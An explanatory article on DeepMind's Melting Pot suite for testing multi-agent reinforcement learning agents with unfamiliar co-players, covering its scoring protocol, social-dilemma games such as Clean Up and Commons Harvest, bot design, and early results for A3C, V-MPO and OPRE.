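# Melting Pot 1.0: how DeepMind tested learning agents with unfamiliar co-players, and what the first results showed

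## What does Melting Pot test, and how?

Melting Pot is a collection of multi-player computer games with tests that measure how well artificial agents interact with players they have never met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and eight colleagues at DeepMind and Google Brain introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, presented in 2021 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The first release had 21 games and about 85 tests.

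The agents in these games learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step an agent receives an observation (here, a small picture of the map around it), picks an action such as moving or turning, and receives a number called the reward. A training program then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. One full run of a game is called an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in most Melting Pot games. A player's total reward over an episode is its return.

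Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learning agents into one game. The reward for an agent's action then depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing their behavior as they learn. For example, whether driving on the left is a good policy depends on which side other drivers use.

### The trouble with familiar partners

Learning agents need co-players to train with, and researchers usually provide them through self-play. Zhang, Xu and colleagues define self-play as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and credit it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. Leibo and his co-authors use the term a little more loosely, for any group of agents that train together. A group's self-play score is the average reward its members earn when they play with each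 other.

A high self-play score is hard to interpret because agents that always meet the same partners can learn habits that work only with those partners, a form of overfitting. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how much scores drop when agents play with unfamiliar partners. They ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between the runs. In a small laser-tag game, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam of light, pairs that had trained together earned a combined 30.44 points per episode, while pairs from different runs earned 20.03, or 34.2% less. On a larger map, where each agent saw a smaller share of the whole, the drop was 71.7%. In an apple-gathering game and a path-finding game, it was only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because agents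 there had little need to coordinate.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argue that self-play did so well against human champions, who were also strangers, because those games were competitive. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In their toy example, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. When two players share the payoff, the same kind of mistake turns an expected 8 points into 1. Partners that train together can also develop private codes. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. In their own experiment, which used a simplified version of the kitchen game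 *Overcooked*, agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with a computer model of human play. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) say in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that off-the-shelf multi-agent training still typically produces arbitrary conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners. They measure the loss much as Lanctot and colleagues did, as the average self-play score minus the average score with partners from other training runs. But *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that one standard method, independent proximal policy optimisation, coped with new teammates about as well as a more elaborate scheme that rotated partners during training, at least in the domain of that study. Agents with high self-play scores may therefore be severely overfitted or not at all, and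 testing them with new partners shows which.

### Why new co-players make a cheap test

Other parts of machine learning have long tested programs on data they never saw in training. A program that learns to label photographs, for example, is tested on new photographs, and researchers compare results on the same unseen set. Leibo and colleagues wanted the same kind of test for multi-agent learning, which had no benchmark that prioritized performance in new situations.

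Labelling another batch of photographs is dull but simple, whereas building another test environment for a reinforcement learner is close to making a new computer game, which somebody has to design and program. Leibo and colleagues noticed that research with many agents offers a way to avoid this work, because each agent's behaviour is part of every other agent's environment. Replacing the players therefore changes the task, even if the map stays the same.

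In *Clean Up*, one of the 21 games, seven players earn reward by picking apples, which grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. The agents under test do best by picking apples if their co-players clean all day, but if the co-players only eat, some of the agents must clean or the apples will soon run out. Changing the co-players therefore turns one game into two quite different tests, and the extra human labour is modest because reinforcement learning can also produce the new co-players.

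The Melting Pot team acknowledge that parts of this idea are older. Game theorists had long run tournaments between rival research groups' strategies, and developers of game-playing systems for *StarCraft II* and *Capture the Flag* had tested their systems against opponents kept out of training. But there was no standing benchmark that did this across many kinds of interaction, from pure competition to pure common interest.

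However, new co-players test only one kind of novelty. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's post announcing the suite, distinguishes changes in the physical environment, such as weather or lighting, from changes in the behaviour of other individuals. The suite deliberately varies the behaviour and keeps the physical environment the same as in training, so an agent could score well and still fail on a slightly different map. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest that used much of the Melting Pot protocol to test agents built on large language models. Its contestants had to design agents without knowing the co-players or the context of the final tests.

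### Three requirements for a fleet of cars

Leibo and colleagues illustrate what agents should be able to do among unfamiliar co-players with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. Each car makes its own decisions, and the company does not know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles or most of the traffic. Their share may also change from day to day, for instance when a competitor recalls a model.

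Such a fleet has to do well across a range of situations in which individuals depend on one another. It has to deal with individuals it never met in training, including humans. Its behavior also has to hold up when we ask "what if everyone behaved like that?", which Leibo and colleagues call a universalization test. For example, a car that forces its way into every gap may save a minute when it is the only one doing so, but if every car did the same, the result would be a traffic jam.

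The universalization question goes back to Kant in moral philosophy, but the Melting Pot team took it from psychology. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, showed that people use it to judge acts that are harmless when a few people do them but ruinous when many do. One fisherman with a powerful new hook catches more and hurts nobody, but if enough fishermen adopt the hook, the fishery collapses. Taken literally, the question would also condemn innocent choices such as becoming a dentist, since society would fall apart if everyone became one. Levine and colleagues conclude that people instead ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do the act.

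Melting Pot takes the literal reading and fills the game with copies of one agent. The copies share a policy, but a policy can contain conditions, so seven copies of "clean the river if nobody else is cleaning" need not all do the same thing at the same moment. Seven copies of "always leave the cleaning to others" will fail, as the designers intend. Universalization has since lost some of its prominence. Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot* project page, which now counts over 50 games and over 256 tests, includes only the other two requirements in its list of what the scores measure.

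### The protocol

Leibo and colleagues condense their method into one "equation": substrate + background population = scenario.

The substrate is the game without its players, meaning the map, the objects, the rules and the rewards. Formally, it is a partially observable Markov game for *N* players. All players choose their actions at once, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and those actions. Each player then receives its own reward, and the rewards of different players may coincide, conflict or do some of each. "Partially observable" means that each player sees only part of the state, which in most substrates is a window of 11 by 11 squares that reaches further ahead than behind. The agents are not told the rules and have to discover them by playing.

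To test a training method, a research group first trains agents on the bare substrate, for as long as it likes and in any way it likes. It may even let the agents see one another's observations and rewards during training, although a policy that relies on this information will do badly once it is no longer available. The trained agents form the focal population. In their own experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained as many agents as the game had player slots, for a billion steps each, with all of them in every episode.

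The background population consists of bots, which are pre-trained co-players that the focal agents have never played with. A scenario combines the substrate with a background population and a fixed split of the player slots between focal agents and bots. Agents may not train on a scenario, for the same reason that an image classifier may not train on its test photographs.

The agents' policies stay frozen during the test, so the agents do not learn from it. Researchers call this zero-shot evaluation. A policy in Melting Pot depends on everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode, so an agent can still watch its co-players for a while and then change its behaviour. But it must have learned to do this in training. Melting Pot is ultimately a test of the training method, and the agents are samples of what that method produces.

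The split of slots between focal agents and bots varies across scenarios, much as the car maker's market share is uncertain. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, and the scenario usually tests whether the focal agents' cooperation survives a minority of outsiders. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, who often have to notice and follow the majority's conventions. There can be more than one visitor, as in several *Clean Up* scenarios where three focal agents join four bots. The paper's appendix also contains "half-and-half" scenarios with equal numbers of each, for example a focal team against a team of bots. Universalization mode has no bots, and the tester fills every slot with copies of one focal agent. Leibo and colleagues admit that this is not strictly a test with strangers, since anyone could build it into training, but they keep it because it helps to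 diagnose failures.

The suite is named for the mixing of two populations. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the report on the revised version, compares this to the mixing of cultures when many immigrants settle in the same place.

### The score

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal players with the bots left out:

$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

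Here *f* is the focal population, $\mathcal{M}$ the substrate and *g* the background population. The list $\mathbf{c}$ records which kind of player fills each slot, with $c_i$ equal to 1 if slot *i* holds a focal agent and 0 if it holds a bot. There are *N* slots, of which *m* are focal. $R_i$ is the total reward of the player in slot *i*, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes, with players drawn afresh from *f* and *g* each time. Multiplying by $c_i$ removes the bots from the sum.

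One of the *Clean Up* scenarios has four focal agents and three bots that only eat and never clean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the focal agents average returns of 12, 8, 10 and 6, and the bots 30, 28 and 32. The focal per-capita return is (12 + 8 + 10 + 6) / 4 = 9. An average over all seven players would be 18 because it would include the bots' higher returns, even though the bots are not being tested.

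Counting everybody would also cause a problem in purely competitive games, as Agapiou and colleagues point out. One player's gain is another's loss, so the total over all players is zero however well anybody plays. Leaving the bots out gives a measure that works across the whole suite, but harm to the bots does not lower it. Leibo and colleagues propose secondary measures for that harm.

### Why the players come from independent draws

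For each fresh draw of players, the tester picks an agent for each focal slot separately and at random from the focal population, so the same agent can be picked twice and another not at all. The developers of a training method therefore cannot choose which of their agents will play together.

Suppose seven agents trained together in *Clean Up* and settled into fixed roles, with two always cleaning and five always picking apples (the numbers are again invented). All seven are present in every training episode, so the arrangement works and the self-play score is high. The tester then draws four of them, independently, to face the three bots that never clean. The chance of drawing no cleaners is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, and in those episodes the river fills with dirt and the apples stop growing. Only a quarter of the draws include exactly two cleaners, as in training. Universalization mode is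 harsher still, because one drawn agent fills all seven places and the river gets either seven cleaners or none.

Leibo and colleagues penalise this kind of specialisation on purpose because they want generalists that can take on whatever job is open. Agents can still divide the labour if they work it out during the episode by responding to what the others are doing. A population can also protect itself by having many members that can clean.

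This demand is right for cars, since no manufacturer chooses which of its vehicles will meet at a junction. It fits less well where an operator always deploys the same team, such as a fixed crew of warehouse robots. A rigid division of labour might be good engineering there, but Melting Pot would still score it lower. In the 2022 version, Agapiou and colleagues relaxed the rule in one respect by adding player roles for asymmetric games, in which slots can differ in what a player sees or can do. The tester now fills each slot from the agents that support its role.

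## Which games and co-players does it use, and why are so many of the games social dilemmas?

Leibo and colleagues wanted Melting Pot's 21 substrates to cover every kind of strategic situation that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning commonly study, not only social dilemmas, in which each individual gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Melting Pot is easy to mistake for a collection of social dilemmas, partly because *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) names it as a predecessor of a suite that consists entirely of them.

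Four of the games are purely competitive: two versions of rock-paper-scissors and two team games, *Capture the Flag* and *King of the Hill*. In others, the players' interests align. Players prepare dishes together in *Collaborative Cooking*, and in *Pure Coordination in the Matrix*, two players who meet earn a reward only if they have chosen the same color, whichever color it is. Most of the rest mix conflict with common interest. The games have two to sixteen players, and most have about eight.

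The suite's designers acknowledge that it lacks turn-based games, games with realistic physics, and games about communication and language, which they call the largest missing category. They describe their chart of which game involves which social concept as only "a rough guide", and it is inconsistent with the paper's text. The chart puts *Clean Up* among the games where common interests outweigh conflict, while the text lists it under the opposite heading.

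### Why mixed motives take up so much room

In their announcement of the suite, Leibo and colleagues point out that sports are zero-sum, open-source software depends on synergy, and supply chains pose coordination problems. Each calls for a different approach, so a broad suite needs to include all three. This explains why the games vary but not why so many of them are mixed-motive.

In their report on the 2022 version, Agapiou and colleagues write that a "clear majority" of its scenarios have mixed incentives because real life does too. They also argue that human perception, memory and planning are unremarkable for a mammal of our size, and that we stand out for our ability to cooperate through things like reciprocity, reputation, norms and institutions. A group of learning agents will develop such abilities only if something stands in the way of cooperation, such as free riding or overuse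 of a shared resource. If a group can escape a dilemma by inventing and enforcing a norm of fairness, its members have a reason to learn what fairness is.

This is a research bet that neither report tests. Earlier work is probably another, more mundane reason. Joel Leibo and several of his co-authors had been building social dilemmas for learning agents since 2017, and some of the best-known substrates are adaptations of those games.

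The line of work began with Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They start from the textbook case of two players who each make a single choice, to cooperate or to defect. Let *R* be the reward each player gets if both cooperate, and *P* the reward if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The game is a social dilemma if

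$$R > P,\qquad R > S,\qquad 2R > T + S,$$

and if at least one of two temptations is present. Greed means that *T* > *R*, so it pays to exploit a cooperator. Fear means that *P* > *S*, so it is better to defect along with a defector than to be exploited by one. The condition 2*R* > *T* + *S* excludes games in which the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

Real cooperation is rarely a single move. It takes many steps and comes in degrees, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. The 2017 experiments used two games. In *Gathering*, two players pick apples and can knock each other out for a while with a beam. In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard case with both greed and fear. Yet agents with larger neural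 networks defected more in *Gathering* and less in *Wolfpack*, a difference that the payoffs alone would not predict. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming a beam at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

### The "in the Matrix" games

The eight substrates with "in the Matrix" in their names each set a textbook game on a map, where players carry out their choice by walking around and collecting things.

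In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, eight players pick up green items, which stand for cooperating, and red items, which stand for defecting. Players can see their own inventory but nobody else's, so an agent that wants to know what another player is up to has to watch it collect. When one player hits another with an interaction beam, the program compares their inventories and pays out rewards. The player who fired counts as the row player and the target as the column player. If $v_{\text{row}}$ and $v_{\text{col}}$ list the shares of each item in the two inventories, the row player receives

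$$r_{\text{row}} = v_{\text{row}}^{T} A\, v_{\text{col}}, \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The first row and column of *A* stand for cooperating and the second for defecting. The column player's rewards are given by the same matrix with rows and columns swapped.

Suppose the row player holds three cooperate items and one defect item, and the column player holds one and three. The row player then counts as cooperating with weight 3/4 and the column player with weight 1/4. Multiplying the weights gives 3/16 for both cooperating, 9/16 for only the row player cooperating, 1/16 for only the column player cooperating and 3/16 for both defecting. The rewards are

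$$r_{\text{row}} = \tfrac{3\cdot 3 + 9\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 1}{16} = 1.0, \qquad r_{\text{col}} = \tfrac{3\cdot 3 + 9\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 0 + 3\cdot 1}{16} = 3.0.$$

With this matrix, the formula for a player's reward simplifies to 1 + 3*q* − *p*, where *p* is the player's own share of cooperate items and *q* is the partner's. The dilemma is that moving from pure defection to pure cooperation lowers a player's own reward by one point but raises the partner's by three.

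The rules add a further penalty for cooperating. The player with the smaller reward loses the encounter, drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps and starts again with an empty inventory. In this game, the loser is always the player with the larger share of cooperate items, unless the rewards are equal, in which case the player who fired wins. Agapiou and colleagues removed this extra penalty in the 2022 version, where both players drop out after an encounter. However, players can choose whom to approach, and each keeps one color for the whole episode, so an agent can learn to avoid a known defector.

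Two more of the eight games, *Chicken* and *Stag Hunt*, are closely related to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Chicken*, the risky choice is "hawk" and the cooperative choice is "dove". In *Stag Hunt*, the cooperative choice is to hunt a stag, which fails if the partner hunts a hare instead.

| Game | Both cooperate (*R*) | Cooperate with a defector (*S*) | Defect on a cooperator (*T*) | Both defect (*P*) | Reason to defect |
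|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prisoner's Dilemma* | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| *Chicken* | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Greed |
| *Stag Hunt* | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Fear |

This version of *Chicken* fails the 2017 definition because 2*R* is 6 and *T* + *S* is 7. Two players who took turns playing hawk would average 3.5 points each, more than the 3 that two doves each get. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues dropped the requirement that 2*R* exceed *T* + *S* when they extended the definition to larger groups in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), so *Chicken* still counts as a social dilemma under their definition.

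### *Clean Up*: paying for what everyone uses

*Clean Up*, the game with the apple orchard and the river, comes from the same 2018 paper. Each apple is worth one point. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, slowing the apples' growth and, beyond a certain level, stopping it. Players earn nothing for cleaning the river, and they can clean only the small stretch right in front of them, so they have to leave the orchard to do it.

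The result is a public goods dilemma, in which someone has to make a personal sacrifice for a benefit that everyone shares. Each player does best by staying among the apples while others clean, but if everyone does this, nobody eats. In the original version, the river starts out just too dirty for any apples to grow, so a group that never learns to clean earns no points.

Hughes and colleagues checked that the game is a dilemma by drawing a Schelling diagram, which shows what a player would earn by cooperating or by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. They forced some agents to free ride by removing their ability to clean, and encouraged the others to clean with a small group reward. The resulting curves fitted the definition. They checked the original five-player game, in which players could fine one another, but Melting Pot's version has seven players and a beam that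 removes anyone it hits for 50 steps. Guo and colleagues later used the same kind of diagram to check the games in their own suite.

Ordinary self-interested learners failed to cooperate in the 2018 version. Groups did much better when each agent lost some reward for being ahead of the others, a crude model of guilt. In these groups, two of the five agents came to do most of the cleaning. Two cleaners at a time is usually best in Melting Pot's version too.

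### *Commons Harvest*: leaving the last apple

In *Commons Harvest* nobody has to work for the apples. Players only have to hold back, which makes it a commons dilemma. An eaten apple can grow back in the same place, and its chance of doing so at each step depends on how many apples remain within a distance of two squares:

- three or more apples: 0.025, an average wait of 40 steps
- two apples: 0.005, or 200 steps
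- one apple: 0.001, or 1,000 steps
- no apples: 0, so it never grows back

An apple with a single neighbor has only about a 63% chance of growing back during a 1,000-step episode, even if a player eats it at the start and nobody eats the neighbor. Once players have eaten every apple in an isolated patch, none grow back there before the episode ends.

A player alone on the map has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until just before the game ends, because it would gain one point but give up all future apples there. When there are other players, one of them may take any apple it leaves. Each player then has a reason to take the last apple before the others do, even though they would all be better off if the patch survived.

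Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) observed this problem among learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They adapted the game from laboratory experiments with people, who often solved it by dividing the map into territories. A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve agents together did well at first, when they moved more or less at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at harvesting that they wiped out the apples halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many as at the start of training. The harvest later recovered because the agents learned to knock one another out of the game with a beam, which left fewer of them harvesting. Overharvesting is harder to recover from in Melting Pot, where an apple with one neighbor grows back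 at a tenth of the rate in the 2017 game.

Melting Pot has three versions of *Commons Harvest*. *Open* has sixteen players and no walls. *Closed* puts the apples in rooms that one player can defend. It builds on a 2017 result from Perolat and colleagues, who found that agents who could keep others out of a territory harvested it sustainably, and that maps with single-entrance regions led to more unequal rewards. A player who controls a room only has to manage its own supply, which is much easier than sharing one with others. *Partnership* gives each room two entrances, so defending a room takes two players.

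### How the bots are made

A scenario also needs co-players that behave in a particular way. Leibo and colleagues make them in three steps.

The designer first decides what a bot should do, then looks for a reward that will teach it. The game software reports events, such as one player eating an apple or hitting another with a beam, and the designer can attach rewards to them. Bots for *Capture the Flag*, for example, get 1 point for knocking out an opponent, 5 for picking up the enemy flag and 25 for capturing it. This makes the bots' task much easier than that of the focal agents, which must learn from only the picture on the screen and the game's own reward.

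The designers then train the bots with at least some partners likely to resemble the focal agents, because the bots will have to cope with focal agents they have never met. In *Running with Scissors in the Matrix*, specialists in rock, paper and scissors train alongside "free" bots that receive the game's ordinary reward. Training partners can also shape how a bot behaves. The aggressive bots in *Territory: Rooms*, a game about claiming land, never got a special reward for aggression, but they trained with agents that did and learned to fight back.

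Finally, the designers check each candidate bot by running 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of other bots, some familiar and some not, and reject candidates that fail to do what they were trained for. This is enough to catch, for example, a bot that was trained to clean but doesn't. The check is less informative about what a bot will do when a focal agent behaves in a way that none of the test partners did.

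Some behavior is too complicated to train with a single reward, so for these cases the team built "puppets". A puppet is a neural network that receives a goal as an extra input, such as to clean or to eat. During training the goal changes at random intervals, and the puppet earns reward for following the current goal. The designer then writes a script that switches the puppet's goal when certain events happen. For example, a few lines of code can produce a bot that cleans when others clean.

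### What the bots in *Clean Up* demand

In two *Clean Up* scenarios, three focal agents join four bots that alternate between cleaning the river for 250 steps and eating for 250. In one scenario, the bots clean first. Focal agents that judge their co-players early and never reassess them will leave the cleaning to the bots and eat, so nobody cleans once the bots switch to eating. In the other, the bots eat first. Focal agents that permanently stop cooperating when a co-player doesn't cooperate will stop before the bots start cleaning. In both scenarios, focal agents do better if they clean while the bots eat and eat while the bots clean.

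Other scenarios use conditional cooperators. In one, five focal agents meet two bots that each clean only while at least two other players are cleaning. Two focal agents have to clean the river to get the bots started. One of them can then leave, because each bot still sees two other players cleaning (the remaining focal agent and the other bot). If both leave, the bots stop too, and it takes two focal agents to restart them.

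With six focal agents and only one such bot, the same condition can leave too few players cleaning. When two focal agents start cleaning, the bot joins them, which makes one more cleaner than is usually efficient. A focal agent might sensibly respond by going back to the orchard. The bot then sees only one other cleaner and leaves as well, and a single cleaner cannot keep the river clean enough for the apples to grow quickly. The group does best by keeping all three players at the river, despite the waste. An agent that had learned the correct rule for its own group, "leave if there are more than two of us", would do badly here. Agapiou and colleagues kept both kinds of bots in the 2022 version, but shortened the turns to 200 steps and made the conditional cooperators harder to get to cooperate.

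### Testing for trust with bots that have none

In *Commons Harvest: Partnership*, two players hold a room with two entrances. Each has to guard one entrance and trust the other to guard the second and to leave enough apples to grow back. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier attempts that current learning agents rarely acquire this kind of trust, so they had to find a way to produce trustworthy partners for the test.

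To solve this, the team drew an invisible line down the middle of each room and penalized the bots during training whenever they crossed it. The bots learned to treat the line as a wall, so each half-room had only one entrance for them, like a room in *Closed*. The team already knew that agents in such rooms learn to defend the entrance and harvest sustainably. The line carries no penalty in the test, but the bots still keep to their side. To a focal agent in the other half, such a bot looks like a partner that guards its own entrance and never takes more than its share.

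The team put these "good partners" into three scenarios, in which four, eight or twelve of the sixteen players are bots. This design makes it possible to test for an ability without first building an agent that has it. One weakness is that the bots guard and share without any notion of trust, so a focal agent that happened to learn the same habit of staying in its own half could presumably do well without one too.

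## How did A3C, V-MPO and OPRE perform?

When Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on the suite in 2021, V-MPO came first on average, OPRE second and A3C third. A rerun a year later changed the ranking. The results for individual games are more informative, especially where agents that did well in training did badly with unfamiliar co-players.

### The algorithms and the experiment

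A3C is a well-established actor-critic method. The actor chooses the agent's actions, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from that point on. If an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely. V-MPO uses almost the same neural network as A3C but updates it with a different rule. It was relatively new in 2021 and among the best methods on many single-agent tests.

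OPRE, short for "options as responses", is the only one of the three designed specifically for games with several learners. It adds a layer of 16 options, patterns of behavior that the agent can switch between. During training, OPRE's critic also receives the co-players' observations. The actor receives only the agent's own observations, and training pushes it towards the options that the critic would pick. In a test, the actor must use those observations alone to choose an option that suits the co-players.

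Leibo and colleagues trained one group of agents for each algorithm in each game. They used the settings from the original publications without tuning them. They also trained a prosocial variant of each algorithm by sharing the reward among all players, except in zero-sum games, where the players' average reward is always zero.

A single training run per game is weak evidence. The laser-tag experiments of 2017 showed that separate runs of the same method can produce quite different behaviour, so a small gap between two algorithms could easily be due to chance.

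### Turning returns into scores

Returns differ enormously between games. A good return is about 0.4 in *Running with Scissors in the Matrix* and several hundred in *Clean Up*. To compare them, Leibo and colleagues added two reference agents. One picks its actions at random. The other is an exploiter, an A3C agent that trains directly on one test scenario for up to a billion steps. They then rescaled each focal per-capita return *x* to a performance score:

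$$\text{score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}}$$

In one *Stag Hunt* scenario, a single focal agent joins seven bots that mostly hunt stag. The random agent earned the lowest return, 2.7, and the exploiter earned the highest, 65.9. Selfish A3C earned 34.2, which gives a score of (34.2 − 2.7) / (65.9 − 2.7) = 0.50. Prosocial A3C earned 20.9, for a score of 0.29.

The exploiter's score is meant to show roughly what is achievable, but it often doesn't. Some bots are such strong opponents that an agent trained against them from the first episode never learns to beat them. Learning is easier in self-play because the opponents start out equally unskilled and improve at the same pace. Exploiters also train on their own individual reward, which is a handicap in games where the focal agents need to cooperate. In the *Clean Up* scenario with three bots that never clean,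 the exploiters earned 0.0 and prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28.4.

A score of 1 therefore means only that an agent did best of those tested, and where the exploiter fails, the other agents' scores are too high. Agapiou and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios in the 2022 version where the exploiter did no better than the random agent. The random agent, which sets the lower end of the scale, can also make scores misleading. In *Coins*, a game they added in 2022, its return is so far below zero that every trained agent gets a high score, although none learned to cooperate.

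### A ranking that did not last

According to Leibo and colleagues, all three algorithms performed similarly in the mixed-motive games, but V-MPO did better in competitive games such as *King of the Hill*, in which two teams of four fight over an area in the middle of the map. The table shows the average returns of focal teams in that game against a team of bots trained to knock out opponents while holding the hill.

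| Focal team | Return |
|---|---|
| V-MPO | 627.8 |
| A3C | −895.0 |
| OPRE | −942.4 |
| Random | −990.6 |
| Exploiter | −991.1 |

A return near −1,000 means the bots held the hill for almost the whole episode. V-MPO beat the bots, while A3C and OPRE barely did better than random play and the exploiter came last. The self-play scores don't show this gap because they are zero for every algorithm.

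V-MPO's advantage did not extend to every competitive game. *Capture the Flag* has the same painting and shooting rules, yet against one team of bots V-MPO scored −12.3 and the other two −12.8, all far below the exploiter's −1.8. In two-player *Running with Scissors*, OPRE was slightly ahead. Among the selfish agents, V-MPO had the highest self-play score in *Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction* (177.6, against 30.6 for A3C and 5.1 for OPRE) but the lowest in *Territory: Rooms* (54.4, against 236.3 for A3C and 220.3 for OPRE). An average over such results depends heavily on which games are in the suite and how many scenarios each one has, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was only a simple evaluation.

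Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger 2022 suite, with three runs per algorithm and game. They renamed A3C "ACB", for actor-critic baseline, because their version had become very different from the original. This time ACB came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last.

Their main explanation is a component called PopArt, which rescales the critic's estimates so that the same training settings work for both tiny and huge rewards. In 2021 only V-MPO had it, and in 2022 all three agents did. If they are right, the first ranking partly reflected which agents had PopArt. V-MPO's huge lead in *King of the Hill*, where returns run to hundreds of points, fits this explanation, but its poor result in *Territory: Rooms*, where returns are also large, does not.

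Besides the PopArt change, Agapiou and colleagues moved the training to different hardware, retuned the settings on a few games and more than tripled the number of scenarios. OPRE's critic now received an average of what the co-players saw, whereas the 2021 version kept each co-player's view separate. The researchers suspect that this averaging hurt OPRE in games with many players. They warn against judging any of the algorithms by these results, which they describe as a rough estimate of how off-the-shelf methods perform.

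### Why prosocial agents did worse overall

On average, agents trained for the good of the group did worse than selfish agents in both 2021 and 2022, even though the suite is full of social dilemmas, where one might expect them to do well.

Part of the trouble arises during training. In a game with sixteen players, an agent that eats an apple worth one point raises the group's average by only a sixteenth of a point, and that small effect is mixed up with those of the other fifteen players. An agent that does nothing still gets its share when the others do well, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem. In *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, where players keep two linked cycles of reactions running, selfish OPRE agents scored 237.9 in self-play and prosocial ones only 5.1.

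In other games, prosocial agents learned to cooperate with each other but did badly with anyone else. In *Stag Hunt*, prosocial OPRE agents scored 41.6 in self-play, while selfish ones scored 29.5. But when a prosocial agent joined seven bots that hunted hares, it earned 2.4, barely more than the random agent's 1.3. A selfish agent earned 26.4 with the same bots. The prosocial agents had apparently never learned to switch to hares.

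The next table compares selfish and prosocial agents in three social dilemmas. Each cell gives the average return of the selfish agents, then that of the prosocial agents.

| Test | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Prisoner's Dilemma*** | | | |
| Self-play | 7.1 / 20.0 | 7.3 / 18.6 | 7.1 / 22.8 |
| One agent visits seven cooperators | 30.9 / 5.7 | 21.3 / 6.0 | 28.2 / 5.5 |
| Six agents host two defectors | 7.4 / 6.3 | 7.0 / 6.2 | 7.3 / 6.6 |
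| Copies of one agent | 7.1 / 19.1 | 7.2 / 18.3 | 6.9 / 21.9 |
| ***Clean Up*** | | | |
| Self-play | 0.0 / 36.9 | 0.0 / 188.6 | 0.0 / 72.8 |
| Four agents host three free riders | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 28.4 | 0.0 / 18.7 |
| Copies of one agent | 0.0 / 20.9 | 0.9 / 13.5 | 0.0 / 16.7 |
| ***Commons Harvest: Open*** | | | |
| Self-play | 16.1 / 51.2 | 16.3 / 65.7 | 16.2 / 64.0 |
| Fourteen agents host two overharvesters | 16.1 / 16.4 | 16.2 / 24.5 | 16.1 / 23.7 |
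| Ten agents host six overharvesters | 16.7 / 5.5 | 15.9 / 13.4 | 16.7 / 10.4 |

In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, prosocial A3C agents earned almost three times as much as selfish ones when they played among themselves. When a single agent joined seven bots that always cooperate, prosocial agents earned less than a fifth as much as selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues attribute such reversals to prosocial agents learning only to cooperate, which lets defectors exploit them. This fits the hare hunters, but it cannot fully explain this result, because these bots never defect. It is also strange that prosocial agents did so much worse with cooperative bots than among themselves.

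Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points, only one more than cooperating. The rest of the gap may come from the rule that the loser of an encounter drops out for a while, since a defector can go straight on to the next cooperator. An agent trained on the group's average reward gained nothing from being the one who stayed in the game. The 2022 results are consistent with this explanation. Winners no longer had this advantage, and Agapiou and colleagues report that prosocial agents did best in the *Prisoner's Dilemma* and *Stag Hunt* games. However, the scenarios and the training had also changed.

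Selfish A3C agents earned even more, 52.3, as visitors among bots that cooperate until partners have defected on them twice and then defect against everyone. Prosocial A3C agents earned 8.7. The designers had expected a visitor to do best by cooperating until shortly before the end of the episode.

### Where prosocial agents did better

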